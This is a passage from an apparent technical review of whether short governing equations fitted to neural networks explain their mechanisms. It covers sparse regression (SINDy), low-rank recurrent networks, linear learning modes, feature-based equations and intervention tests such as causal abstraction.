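They therefore propose that a learned model is interpretable if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it supplies an empirical component of a model derived from those principles. They accept that different fields treat different principles as basic. For a neural network, the natural counterpart of a basic principle is the exact update rule. The equations for u and K in the two-weight network meet this standard because they can be derived from gradient flow in a few lines.

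One consequence is that interpretability depends on what people know at the time. Kepler had completed his three laws of planetary motion by 1619, but he had no idea why they held. On Rowan and Doostan's definition, they became interpretable about 70 years later, when Newton derived them. For a circular orbit of radius r and period T, the third law takes two lines. The planet needs an inward acceleration of 4π²r/T², and the gravity of a sun of mass M supplies GM/r². Equating them gives

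T² = (4π²/GM)r³

Newton's derivation of Kepler's third law explains why the constant for the planets depends on the sun's mass and why Jupiter's moons obey the same law with a different constant. The mechanism existed before anyone derived the law from it, so an equation that nobody can interpret today may also reflect a mechanism.

Rowan and Doostan also defend sparsity this way, arguing that theorists might one day derive a short equation but are very unlikely to derive the exact formula of a deep network. That is a good reason to look for short equations, but it does not mean that every short equation can be derived. The Titius–Bode law, another short rule for the planets, has no accepted derivation. It dates from the eighteenth century and gives the planets' distances from the sun as 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ times the Earth's. It was about 2% off for Uranus, which astronomers discovered later,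 but it puts Neptune at 38.8 times the Earth's distance, when the true figure is 30.1.

Rowan makes a stronger case for SINDy in *From inverse problems to neural operators*, arguing that a fitted model can be trusted outside its training data only if it has the same mathematical form as the process that generated the data and if the data determine its parameters uniquely. A sparse regression can satisfy both conditions. He demonstrates this with simulated data from a reaction-diffusion equation, using a library of nine terms that includes the correct ones. The regression recovers an equation that remains accurate well outside the training data, while neural networks fitted to the same data quickly lose accuracy there.

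This convincingly demonstrates what SINDy can do when its assumptions hold, but Rowan ensured that they held by choosing both the equation and the library. Uniqueness alone would not have been enough, because a straight line fitted to points from a parabola has a unique slope and intercept but the wrong shape. Nobody has shown that SINDy's assumptions hold for a language model, so the argument does not yet apply to one.

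### When brevity does count as evidence

Sparsity is much better evidence of mechanism if the analyst chose the coordinates beforehand, for reasons unrelated to the length of the equation. The coordinates might be quantities that appear in a derivation, such as u and K, or features that separate experiments have identified. Wasilewski and colleagues chose feature strength and overlap because of what these quantities measure, so the form of the relation between them can't be attributed to a search for convenient axes. If an analyst instead tries 50 projections and reports the one with the shortest equation, the one-in-three-billion calculation no longer applies.

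The same terms should also reappear after changes that ought not to matter. If a method learns its own coordinates, an analyst should run it from several random starts, as Champion and colleagues did, and compare the equations after allowing for shifts and rotations of the coordinates. Retraining the network is a different test, because a term that appears in only one trained network may still describe that network correctly, even though it is not a general law of such networks.

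Changing the library can reveal terms that only approximate others. For a pendulum that swings less than 0.5 radians either way, sin x and x − x³/6 differ by at most 0.0003. A polynomial library would return two terms and a library with sines would return one, with almost equal accuracy. Data from wider swings would distinguish the two expressions, since at 3 radians sin x is 0.14 and x − x³/6 is −1.5.

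New data matter most when they cover new states, since any number of settled runs could return the same two-term law for Ding's oscillator.

An equation that meets all these conditions probably captures a real regularity, but it can still omit the parts that produce it. Rowan and Doostan give the gas laws as an example. Scientists measured pressure, volume and temperature independently, and the same short equation held approximately for many gases, yet for decades they learned nothing about molecules from it. A researcher can learn whether the terms of a network's equation correspond to anything inside the network only by comparing them with its weights and components.

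## Tracing the terms to weights, features and circuits

To trace an equation to a network, a researcher has to match its variables, coefficients and terms to things inside the network. Each variable should be measurable there, such as the activity of a group of units or the strength of a feature. Each coefficient should be calculable from the weights. Each term should describe what some component does, so that removing the component would remove the term from the equation.

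Tracing an equation's terms to weights, features and circuits is easiest when researchers derive the equation from the weights, and hardest when they fit it to recordings alone.

### A recurrent network with one feedback loop

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, study networks of N units in which unit i receives a total input xᵢ and sends out tanh(xᵢ), a curve that levels off at −1 and 1. With no outside input, the units obey

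dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ tanh(xⱼ)

where Jᵢⱼ is the weight from unit j to unit i. The weights have a random part and a structured part. Leave out the random part for now, and let the structured part be

Jᵢⱼ = mᵢnⱼ/N

Mathematicians call this a rank-one matrix, because a single pair of vectors, m and n, fixes all N² weights. Substituting it gives

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + mᵢ × (1/N)Σⱼ nⱼ tanh(xⱼ)

The sum is the same for every unit. The units therefore influence one another through a single number, an average of their outputs weighted by n, which returns to each unit in proportion to mᵢ. Nothing sustains activity in any other pattern, so it fades as e⁻ᵗ. What remains has the form xᵢ = κmᵢ, where κ measures how far the network's state lies along m. Putting this into the equation and dividing by mᵢ leaves

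dκ/dt = −κ + (1/N)Σⱼ nⱼ tanh(κmⱼ)

This equation is closed, and it replaces N equations with one. (Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic define κ as the weighted average itself, which has the same value once the network has settled.) When κ is small, tanh y is close to y − y³/3, so

dκ/dt ≈ (⟨nm⟩ − 1)κ − (⟨nm³⟩/3)κ³

where the angle brackets stand for averages over the units. Every term now has a source in the network:

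| Term | What produces it |
|---|---|
| −κ | Each unit's input leaks away |
| ⟨nm⟩κ | Activity along m returns to the units through the weights |
| −(⟨nm³⟩/3)κ³ | The units saturate, so strong activity returns in a smaller proportion |

If ⟨nm⟩ is below 1, the leak is stronger than the feedback and activity dies out. Above 1, the feedback is stronger, and the network settles into one of two opposite states.

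### When the better fit is harder to trace

Suppose every mᵢ is 1 or −1, and n = 1.5m. Both averages are then 1.5, and the cubic equation becomes

dκ/dt ≈ 0.5κ − 0.5κ³

which settles at κ = 1.00 or −1.00. The exact equation is dκ/dt = −κ + 1.5 tanh κ, which settles at about 1.29 or −1.29. The cubic is off by more than a fifth because it exaggerates the saturation. At κ = 1.29, tanh κ is 0.86, but κ − κ³/3 is only 0.57.

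A regression would do better. If the recorded states are spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5, the best-fitting cubic is roughly

dκ/dt = 0.40κ − 0.24κ³

which settles close to 1.3, almost exactly right. But its coefficients no longer match the weights. Someone who used the formulas above to work backwards from it would conclude that ⟨nm⟩ is 1.4 and ⟨nm³⟩ about 0.7, when both are 1.5. The regression has adjusted the coefficients to make up for the missing higher powers of κ. So even when an equation has the right variable and the right kind of terms, and forecasts well, its coefficients may not be the quantities that a derivation would identify.

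The regression also returns a single value for κ, 0.40, which doesn't show how much the leak and the feedback each contribute. A researcher could separate them by comparing networks with different weights, since the leak would stay the same while the feedback changed.

Recordings of activity reveal only part of the loop. When Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic gave a network of 3,500 units a constant input, with a different strength for each unit, the average activity stayed close to the plane spanned by m and the input pattern, and PCA found that plane. Recordings therefore show the pattern in which the loop drives the units. They don't reveal n, which appears in both averages and determines which activity drives the loop. To learn n, a researcher needs the weights or suitable experiments.

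Adding the random weights produces activity in the other N − 1 directions, which weakens the feedback, so the theory must include the variance of the units' inputs as well as κ. If the random weights are strong enough, the network becomes chaotic.

### Different weights, same equation

When every mᵢ is 1 or −1, n affects the equation for κ only through ⟨nm⟩. A network with n = 1.5m in every unit therefore has the same exact equation as one with n = 3m in half its units and n = 0 in the rest, because ⟨nm⟩ is 1.5 in both.

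If we force the outputs of the second half of the units to zero, ⟨nm⟩ in the first network falls to 0.75 and activity dies out. In the second network, those units contributed nothing to the loop, so ⟨nm⟩ stays at 1.5 and the two stable states remain. We cannot predict this difference from the equation for κ, but we can easily calculate it from the weights. The two-weight network had the same ambiguity.

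The derivation shows how a leak, a feedback loop and saturation combine to produce two stable states. That seems enough to count as a mechanistic explanation of the two states, even though the loop runs through many units at once. It doesn't explain what any particular unit contributes.

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic also know m and n because they chose them. They show that networks with one or two such loops can perform four tasks, the hardest of which requires evaluating one of two inputs depending on context. In a trained network, a researcher would first have to find a low-rank part of the weights and check that it accounts for the behaviour. If the rest of the matrix also affects the behaviour, the equation for κ leaves out part of the mechanism.

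### Modes of learning in linear networks

Saxe and colleagues obtained traceable equations for training. Their network has two weight matrices and no nonlinear units, so its output is just the input multiplied by both matrices. They split the correlations between the training inputs and targets into modes, each of which pairs a pattern of inputs with a pattern of outputs and has a strength s. For suitable starting weights, every mode learns independently:

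τ da/dt = b(s − ab)
τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

Here a and b are the strengths of the mode in the first and second matrices, and τ is one over the learning rate. Each mode follows the same equations as the two-weight network, with s as the target. A mode's learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns a mode of strength 4 about four times as fast as a mode of strength 1.

The coefficients can be fully traced to the data and the learning rate. The weights enter through the variables, but the variables don't determine the weights uniquely, because the starting weights contain an arbitrary rotation of the hidden layer that cancels when the two matrices are multiplied. Depending on the rotation, each mode can have its own hidden unit or involve every hidden unit. The equations are the same in both cases, so a researcher can't use them to identify which hidden units carry a mode.

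From other starting weights, the equations contain extra terms in which the modes compete. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) gives a similar condition for deeper linear networks, that the strengths evolve on their own if the patterns that define the modes stay fixed. In simulations by Saxe and colleagues, the independent equations were still a good approximation when the starting weights were small and random. The equations also roughly described a network of tanh units on the same task, though Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the problem.

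The 15 averages that Wang and colleagues derived for a ReLU network are easier to locate, because a researcher can list the units behind each one. The same five averages per group work for leaky ReLU units, which let through a fraction of each negative input. More general piecewise-linear units need eight per group.

### Equations built into the architecture

Engineers can avoid the tracing problem by making the equation part of the network. Gao and colleagues point out that stepping a SINDy equation forward with Euler's method has the form of a recurrent network, so its coefficients can be trained like any other weights. *T-SHRED* (Yermakov, Zoro and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to transformers that reconstruct a whole physical field, such as global sea-surface temperature, from 50 sensors. In its SINDy-Attention design, each attention head passes its output through a library of candidate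 functions with trainable coefficients, and small coefficients are periodically deleted during training.

Every coefficient is then a weight in a known head, so matching terms with components is trivial. The variables are harder to interpret because they are coordinates the head learned during training, and nobody has identified them with temperature, pressure or anything else.

The equations are also not very sparse. For the experiment on interpretability, Yermakov and colleagues used two layers with two heads each, three coordinates per head and a library containing only a constant and the coordinates. This allows 48 coefficients, and their published equations for sea-surface temperature keep 42. With this library, the new layer multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant, much like an ordinary layer, except that a few entries are zero. Calling the result a rate of change is a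 further interpretation, because the published formula applies it once and passes the output on.

A comparison across datasets raises a more serious doubt. Yermakov and colleagues print equations for sea temperature, a simulated plasma and a simulation of shallow water on a rotating planet. This is the third equation of the second head in the first layer:

| Dataset | Printed equation for dz₂/dt |
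|---|---|
| Sea-surface temperature | −0.423 + 0.492z₀ + 0.278z₁ + 0.764z₂ |
| Plasma | −0.412 + 0.432z₀ + 0.268z₁ + 0.871z₂ |
| Shallow water | −0.610 + 0.391z₀ + 0.426z₁ + 0.607z₂ |

Many of the other equations also look alike across the three datasets. A plasma and the ocean's surface are unlikely to obey nearly the same law in coordinates learned separately for each. More likely, the coefficients stayed close to shared random starting values while the rest of the network adapted around them. If so, the equations reflect those starting values more than the data. Yermakov and colleagues trained networks from five random seeds on each dataset, and comparing their equations would help settle this, but the printed equations come from one seed per dataset.

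SINDy-Attention was more accurate than the other transformers in the comparison, but recurrent networks had the lowest error on all three datasets. On sea temperature, the small version with readable equations had an error of 0.0045, compared with 0.0019 for the best transformer and 0.0015 for the best recurrent network. Yermakov and colleagues attribute the higher error to cutting the number of coordinates from 100 to 6, not to the sparse layer.

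None of this explains an ordinary transformer, which has no such layer. At most, it shows that a network with sparse terms can do the same job, possibly in a different way. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* gives a better idea of what an equation for an ordinary transformer would have to describe. The study computed an exact linear approximation to each layer of three language models, which shows how a small change in the layer's input alters its output. In Llama 3.1 8B, the early layers mostly rotate such changes, while the late layers mostly stretch or shrink them. One layer's strongest output directions overlap with the next layer's most sensitive input directions about as much as random directions would. That makes it harder to find a few coordinates that work at every depth.

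Yet when the study multiplied the approximations for all 32 layers together, small changes at the start survived to the end in only about seven of 4,096 directions. So a short equation for how small changes spread through the network might be possible. The study also grouped the stream's coordinates by how strongly their values are correlated, and tested whether coordinates that bridge several groups are the ones a layer amplifies. In OLMo 3 7B, the link was significant in none of the 32 layers before training and in 24 afterwards. This connects the dynamics to groups of correlated coordinates inside the network, but such a group isn't yet a feature or a circuit.

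### Fitting one component at a time

Finding a formula for the whole network may be too ambitious. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) choose a single component, record its inputs and outputs, and search for a formula that connects them. The search evolves formulas from basic operations and does not need a list of candidate terms. They can then replace the component with the formula and see how well the network still works. Because they choose the component before searching for a formula, it is clear which part of the network the formula is supposed to describe.

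The search for formulas worked best on a graph network that predicts the motion of particles. One sub-network takes a pair of particles and calculates how the first affects the second, and a separate part of the network adds up the effects. Tan and colleagues recovered the true force law from that sub-network in all four systems they tried, including springs and electric charges. The same search on the raw data failed, which they attribute to the number of possible combinations. If there are 1,000 candidate formulas for the force and 1,000 for the way forces combine, searching for both at once means considering a million pairs, while searching for each separately means considering only 2,000 formulas.

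This success depended on a component with one well-defined job. Tan and colleagues also describe work by Vafa and colleagues (2025), who trained transformers on planetary orbits. The transformers predicted the orbits accurately, but symbolic regression on their predictions gave different force laws for different samples and did not recover Newton's law.

An equation meant to explain a network should reproduce the network's mistakes, so a formula can predict too well to be a good explanation. Tan and colleagues trained a network on high-dimensional data generated from a single Lorenz trajectory, then replaced its central component with formulas. On 200 new trajectories, the formulas predicted better than the original network. Tan and colleagues suggest that the network had overfitted its one trajectory with piecewise rules of thumb. If so, the formulas are useful for studying the Lorenz system,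 but they leave out what the network actually computes.

The results for language models are less encouraging. Tan and colleagues replaced between one and seven MLP layers with formulas in a reduced set of PCA coordinates. The model's predictions got worse, but at most settings the PCA step alone made them almost as bad. The formulas therefore closely approximated what remained after the PCA step, but that step had discarded information the model needed.

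*Scientific Machine Learning of Chaotic Systems Learns Reduced-Order Equations for Neural Populations* (2025) has the opposite problem, because its variables are meaningful but its coefficients are untraceable. It starts from a known model of a population of neurons, whose variables include the firing rate and the average voltage. Small neural networks learn to correct this model for missing connections between neurons, and a sparse regression expresses the corrections as nine terms. The resulting equation fits a population with 50% of the possible connections, but it must be retuned for other levels of connectivity. In the rank-one network, by contrast, the new coefficient can be calculated from the changed weights with the formula ⟨nm⟩.

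### Sparse regression on a trained graph network

Guerra and colleagues come closest to using SINDy to explain an existing network. They fitted it to networks that distinguish real epidemics from shuffled ones with 85% to 99% accuracy.

Guerra and colleagues infer from a large coefficient that the contact strongly drives the hidden state and therefore matters to the network's decision. But their scores measure only how well large coefficients pick out the contacts that transmitted the infection. Transmission is a fact about the simulated epidemic, and the network receives everyone's infection status as input at every step. Its hidden states would probably contain some information about who infected whom even if its decision did not depend on that information.

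The networks could ignore transmission and tell the simulated epidemics from the shuffled versions without using the contacts, just by checking whether infected people stay infected. In the simulated epidemics they do, while in the shuffled versions the infection jumps to a new random set of people at each step. Nobody has shown that these networks use this shortcut, but the score against true transmissions cannot rule it out.

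The scores also do not track the networks' accuracy. On one dataset of online contacts, the convolutional network classified 96% of cases correctly, but its coefficients scored only 0.68. The network may have relied on something other than transmission, or the regression may have missed what it relied on. The scores measure agreement with known facts, which Guerra and colleagues call plausibility. They distinguish this from faithfulness, which concerns what the network uses, and leave faithfulness to future work. They compare their scores for people with a saliency map, a standard method that measures how sensitive the output is to each input, but make no such comparison for contacts. Repeating the regression on an untrained network would be a useful control, since any score it achieved could not come from training.

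The coefficients don't correspond to weights either. The networks apply the same weights to every person, while the regression fits separate coefficients for each person in each epidemic. Those coefficients must therefore depend on the person's circumstances as well as on the network. A governing equation for the network would use the same coefficients for everyone, and differences between people would come from the states of their contacts.

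Using the linear method DMD, Guerra and colleagues found one quantity with a clear meaning. The sum of the deviations of each person's state from the average is proportional to the number of people infected, which suggests that the network counts them. But shuffling doesn't change that number, so the count alone can't separate the two classes, as Guerra and colleagues acknowledge. They also applied both methods to networks that recognise human movements. The explanations highlighted plausible body parts, such as the arms when someone changes a weapon, but there was no ground truth to compare them with.

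### Writing the equation in features

PCA coordinates are hard to interpret, so replacing them with features would help. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection, called a dictionary. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained sparse autoencoders on GraphCast, a weather-forecasting network with 36.7 million parameters. GraphCast represents the globe as 40,962 points, each with a vector of 512 numbers. One of their autoencoders rewrote each vector as a sum of at most 32 directions from a dictionary of 4,096.

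Dictionary learning and SINDy both assume that a few elements of a large collection are enough to describe the data. *SINDy-KANs* (2026) lists the need to choose the functions by hand as a disadvantage of SINDy, so a dictionary learned from data looks like an improvement.

However, a sparse autoencoder adds up directions to reconstruct the network's state at one moment, whereas SINDy adds up functions of the state to give its rate of change. A dictionary can therefore replace PCA but not SINDy's library of candidate functions, because it contains no information about how one feature affects another.

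There is good evidence that features make better variables than single neurons, at least for some phenomena. MacMillan and Ouellette looked for a feature that is active where there is a tropical cyclone. They scored each candidate with F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cyclones detected, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The best feature scored 0.48 and the best neuron 0.01. Strengthening or weakening that feature did the same to the storms in the forecast. For atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, the best neuron scored 0.30, higher than the features from one of the autoencoders. Some features tracked GraphCast's computational grid rather than the weather, so an equation that used them could describe the grid.

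MacMillan and Ouellette leave the interactions between features to future work, and an equation would have to consist of those interactions. Finding such an equation would be difficult because 4,096 features have about 8.4 million pairwise products, which would make the library enormous. The 32 active features also change from moment to moment, so variables would keep dropping out of the equation and returning. Finally, the autoencoder reconstructs the activations imperfectly, and whatever it misses can still affect the next state.

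GraphCast has one advantage over a language model here. To forecast ten days ahead, it runs 40 times with the same weights, advancing six hours each time. A researcher could record the same layer on every run and use one dictionary throughout, whereas an equation across layers would require matching features between different dictionaries. But GraphCast turns its internal state back into weather maps after every run and starts the next run from the two most recent maps. The features in one layer may therefore not contain everything needed to predict their next values.

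A researcher could use the weights to shrink the library of candidate terms. Suppose one feature is a direction d in an early layer, and a later feature's strength depends on how far the activations lie along a direction e. If the layers in between act like a matrix A, increasing the first feature by one unit changes the second by e · (Ad). The average ⟨nm⟩ in the rank-one network is the simplest case, where activity along n drives the loop, which in turn drives activity along m. The researcher could calculate this effect for many pairs of features and keep only the pairs where it is sizeable.

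In a real network, A is only an approximation that changes with the input. These changes help show which terms the equation needs. If e · (Ad) stays near 0.4 for all inputs, a linear term with coefficient 0.4 is enough. If it is 0.4 when a third feature is absent and rises steadily to 1.2 as that feature reaches full strength, the equation needs a product of the first and third features. If it varies in no recognisable pattern, there is probably no short equation in those features, however well a regression seems to fit.

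## Testing the equation by intervening on the network

Two networks can produce the same recordings by different mechanisms, so an equation that fits the recordings may describe the wrong mechanism. Researchers can expose the mistake by changing the network partway through a run and checking whether the equation predicts what happens next.

### The right fit from the wrong mechanism

In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (2024), Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues built two networks that add up an incoming signal over time, which requires retaining past input for much longer than a single unit can. One is a line attractor, in which activity along one direction feeds back just strongly enough to cancel its natural decay, so the activity keeps its level when the input stops. The other is a feedforward chain, which passes activity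 from one stage to the next without any stage feeding back to itself. The researchers recorded 5% of the units in each network and fitted a linear model with five variables to each set of recordings.

Both models reproduced the recordings very well, and both described a line attractor. In each model, the slowest variable decayed more than 64 times as slowly as the next slowest, whereas earlier work had treated a factor of two as a sign of a line attractor. But the chain has no such slow direction. Qian and colleagues explain that a chain needs many stages to retain a signal for long, so in a model with only five variables, one variable has to be very slow.

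A simplified chain with 100 stages shows how an intervention would reveal this. Measure time in units of a single stage's decay time, and let zₖ be the activity of stage k:

dz₁/dt = −z₁, and dzₖ/dt = −zₖ + zₖ₋₁ for the other stages

If S is the total activity, almost everything cancels when we add these equations up:

dS/dt = −z₁₀₀

A pulse entering the first stage takes about 100 time units to reach the last one. For the first 50 units, S changes by less than one part in a billion, so an analyst recording S during this period would fit dS/dt = 0, the equation of a line attractor. Suppose the analyst doubles S. If the extra activity goes into the first stage, S stays doubled for a long time, as the equation predicts. If it goes into the last stage, 95% of the extra activity disappears within three time units.

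Partial observation doesn't always cause this problem. Qian and colleagues show that when the connections are symmetric and noise drives the network, the fitted model has a line attractor if and only if the network does. But they also obtained false attractors from some low-rank networks, and the rank-one network in the previous section belongs to that family. Researchers can record every unit of an artificial network, but projecting thousands of activations onto three coordinates discards most of that data.

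Knowing a network's wiring can help a model predict how the network responds to intervention. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) fitted models to a simulated zebrafish brain with known connections. An unconstrained model largely missed the input that one group of neurons receives from another, and compensated with feedback inside the receiving group. A second model was told which connections existed between the two groups but not how strong they were, and it recovered their strengths and signs. When the system was pushed into an extreme state, the unconstrained model produced oscillations absent from the simulated brain, while the constrained model closely followed the true recovery.

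### Two routes that should agree

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives a general condition for a simple model to describe a detailed one correctly under interventions:

τ(Solve(M_I)) = Solve(M\*_ω(I))

Here M is the network and M\* is the simple model. I is a change to the network, and ω(I) is the matching change to the simple model. Solve computes the values of all variables after the change, and τ converts the network's values into those of the simple model.

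For a governing equation, τ is the projection. The left-hand side means changing the network, letting it run and projecting the result. The right-hand side means changing the equation's variable and letting the equation run. The two routes commute if they give the same trajectory for every change in a stated set. With no change, the condition is an ordinary forecasting test.

The condition depends on ω, which specifies which changes to the network count as, say, "set κ to 2". Take the rank-one network again, with every mᵢ equal to 1 and every nᵢ equal to 1.5. Then κ is the average input to the units, and when all the units have the same input, it follows dκ/dt = −κ + 1.5 tanh κ exactly. Starting from 2, the equation predicts that κ will fall to 1.29 and stay there. But many different sets of inputs have an average of 2:

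| Inputs after the change | Initial dκ/dt | Where κ settles |
|---|---|---|
| All units at 2 | −0.55 | 1.29 |
| Half at 4, half at 0 | −1.25 | 1.29 |
| 10% at 29, 90% at −1 | −2.88 | −1.29 |

In the last row, the network ends up in the opposite state because the many units at −1 dominate the feedback. A unit's output can't exceed 1, so a unit at 29 outputs hardly more than a unit at 2.

*Causal Abstraction* provides a standard way to choose the change. The researcher rewrites the network's state in a full set of new coordinates that includes κ, sets κ to 2, holds the other coordinates fixed and converts the result back to the original coordinates. If the other coordinates are the units' differences from the average, this adds the same amount to every unit. If the units had equal values beforehand, the result is the first row of the table.

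However, the effect of raising κ depends on which other coordinates are held fixed. Suppose a researcher describes the state of a 1,000-unit network by κ and the inputs of units 2 to 1,000. Raising κ from 1.29 to 2 while keeping those inputs fixed means raising the input of unit 1 by 710. The feedback would barely change, and κ would quickly fall back. With PCA, researchers usually change one component and keep the others fixed, which moves the state straight along that component.

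To meet the interventionist standard, a researcher should therefore say which changes the equation is supposed to cover. The equation for κ meets this standard if the claim covers only equal changes to all units that start from the same input, but not if the claim is that κ alone determines what happens next.

### Displacing a transformer's state

*Transformer Dynamics* tested whether Llama 3.1 8B returns to its usual path after a disturbance. It projected the residual stream onto two principal components and laid a grid of points, typically ten by ten, over the plane. While the model processed a single sentence, the study replaced its state at a chosen layer with each point in turn and followed the state through later layers.

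The trajectories tended to return towards the undisturbed one after replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, but often ended up far from it after replacements at layer 0. Replacements at layer 31 had an even larger effect, but that is the model's last layer, so the trajectories had almost no opportunity to return.

A displacement in the residual stream would persist if each layer's update stayed the same. The partial return therefore means that the middle layers changed their updates in a way that reduced the displacement. An equation for these two coordinates would need to reproduce that reduction and its dependence on depth.

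But the study changed much more than two coordinates. To rebuild a state of 4,096 numbers from two, it set every other direction to its average value, which erased most of what the state contained about the sentence. The standard intervention would have left those directions unchanged. The return could therefore partly reflect how later layers respond to a state that has lost most of its information. A useful control would set the other directions to their averages but leave the two coordinates at their original values.

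The study did not fit an equation, so it made no prediction of how far or how fast each trajectory should return. It acknowledges that such large jumps may not show how the model responds to subtler changes, and suggests swapping in activations from other inputs instead, which would make it easier to keep the disturbed states realistic.

### Blocking directions during training

Honarvar (2026), in *Mode Dynamics*, intervened on training, with better controls. The method starts from saved copies of a network's weights θ. Subtracting each copy from the next gives a list of updates, and singular value decomposition, the calculation behind PCA, breaks these into modes. Each mode v is a fixed direction in which many weights move together, and its amplitude c varies over training:

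θ(t+1) − θ(t) = c₁(t)v₁ + c₂(t)v₂ + …

Honarvar calculates how much a mode changes the network's output by multiplying the mode's amplitude by the slope of the output in the mode's direction. The slope depends on the current weights. In the two-weight network, for example, a small change in a changes the output aw by w times as much, so the same change in a has a larger effect once w has grown. When Honarvar kept the slopes at their initial values, the reconstructed output became steadily less accurate as training went on.

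With up-to-date slopes, a few modes were enough to reconstruct the output of small networks. In 15 runs on a sine curve, the ten modes with the largest effect on the output gave an average R² of 0.998 at epoch 20,000, though the reconstruction became less accurate later in training.

A reconstruction can have a high R² and still fail to reproduce a model's predictions. Honarvar also analysed the public training record of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Twenty of the 50 modes reconstructed the change in the model's output scores on held-out text with an R² of 0.967, but the reconstruction never predicted the same next token as the model. This can happen because R² takes all 50,304 scores into account, and the predicted token depends only on which score is highest. Numerical error caused some of the disagreement, since even the complete updates matched the model's prediction only 77% of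 the time at the same settings.

These reconstructions use amplitudes measured in the run itself. Without a rule for how the amplitudes change, the modes do not form a governing equation and cannot forecast training. The modes could still be good candidates for an equation's variables if training depends on them, and Honarvar's intervention tested whether it does.

Honarvar trained a small transformer with 13,472 parameters on an induction task, using 864 sequences. The model was given a short sequence in which one token appeared twice, and had to predict the token that had followed it the first time. Honarvar identified the model's leading modes, then retrained it from the same initial weights, removing the part of every gradient that lay along those modes so that the weights could not move in those directions.

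There were two controls. One blocked other modes from the same run in which the weights had moved by a similar amount, but with less effect on the output. The other blocked scrambled versions of the leading modes, made by shuffling the entries within each block of weights and flipping some of their signs. This is the accuracy on 216 held-out sequences after 7,000 steps, averaged over five runs:

| What was blocked | 1 mode | 3 modes | 5 modes |
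|---|---|---|---|
| Leading modes | 29.8% | 21.5% | 38.6% |
| Modes with similar movement | 89.1% | 86.1% | 87.0% |
| Scrambled leading modes | 95.7% | 96.0% | 95.8% |

With nothing blocked, accuracy was 95.7%. Guessing among the six possible tokens would score about 17%.

The comparison with modes of similar movement is more convincing, because the network had used those directions while learning. The scrambled modes are a much weaker control. In a space of 13,472 dimensions, a scrambled direction is usually almost at right angles to the gradient, so blocking it removes hardly any of it.

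The blocked networks might only have been learning more slowly. With five leading modes blocked, accuracy rose from 38.6% at step 7,000 to 48.3% at step 10,000, when training stopped. Blocking five modes did less harm than blocking three, so Honarvar does not claim that more suppression causes more damage. That difference could be chance, since there were only five runs and they varied widely.

The experiment gives good evidence that these directions matter for learning this task within 10,000 steps. It doesn't test an equation, because no equation predicted that accuracy would fall to 29.8%. Honarvar also had to finish one run to find the modes, and did not trace them to particular components or circuits.

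### When several explanations pass

Even if an equation predicted the results of interventions, other explanations might predict them equally well. This resembles the problem of several equations fitting the same recordings, except that here the rival explanations also match the intervention results.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) searches for rival explanations in a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is true and that the inputs are not both true. Another checks whether the first input is true and the second false, or the second true and the first false.

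To test whether a network follows such an algorithm, researchers use interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, replace an internal value with the value from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms, and both passed perfectly, under a total of 159 ways of matching them to the network's units. When they required only that a circuit reproduce the network's output, which is a weaker standard, they found 85 circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

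When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. But training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so few distinct interventions could separate the candidates. A language model allows far more interventions, but nobody can enumerate its candidate explanations to see how many would survive.

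Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove more generally that researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they may use any invertible map to translate the network's states into the algorithm's variables. The proof needs fairly mild assumptions, roughly that each layer's state still distinguishes the inputs and can lead to any output. A sufficiently flexible map can then recover the input from the state, compute whatever variable the algorithm needs and present it as a coordinate. When the researcher changes that coordinate, the inverse map chooses a state that leads to the required output.

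Sutter and colleagues showed this with randomly weighted language models and the task of completing sentences such as "When Ana and Luis arrived, Luis handed a book to", where the answer is Ana. The models had learned nothing, yet an algorithm for the task matched them on 100% of the interchange interventions. The match came from the flexibility of the map between model and algorithm, much as a flexible change of coordinates can turn almost any equation into dz/dt = 1.

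One reply is to restrict the map, usually by requiring it to be linear. Sutter and colleagues agree that this avoids the trivial result, but there is evidence that networks represent some information nonlinearly, and they see no principled way to balance a map's simplicity against its accuracy. They also found that a less complex map was enough for a perfect match as training progressed. This suggests a practical compromise of applying the same kind of map to an untrained network and measuring how much better the trained one does.

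How researchers obtain the map also matters. Some methods adjust it until the interventions succeed, which makes success weaker evidence for the equation. The interventions are a much fairer test if researchers compute the map as a PCA projection from ordinary recordings and then keep it fixed.

Another reply is to count equivalent explanations as one. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They estimate this by altering parts of each network that don't affect the behaviour, then checking whether the variants' internal representations still distinguish the two networks. A score of 1 means that the representations don't distinguish them.

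They tested the method on networks they had built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Networks that sorted the list by different procedures scored 0.43 on average when compared with one another, but only 0.01 when compared with networks that counted. On the sentence-completion task above, the average was 0.73 or 0.92 within the GPT-2 and Pythia families and 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. For the language models, though, they relied on those earlier findings to decide which parts the method could safely alter.

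Equivalence is easier to define for governing equations. Two equations are equivalent if a change of variables turns one into the other and they predict the same results for the same changes to the network. By this standard, rotating the coordinate axes does not produce a different explanation, even if it changes the equation's terms.

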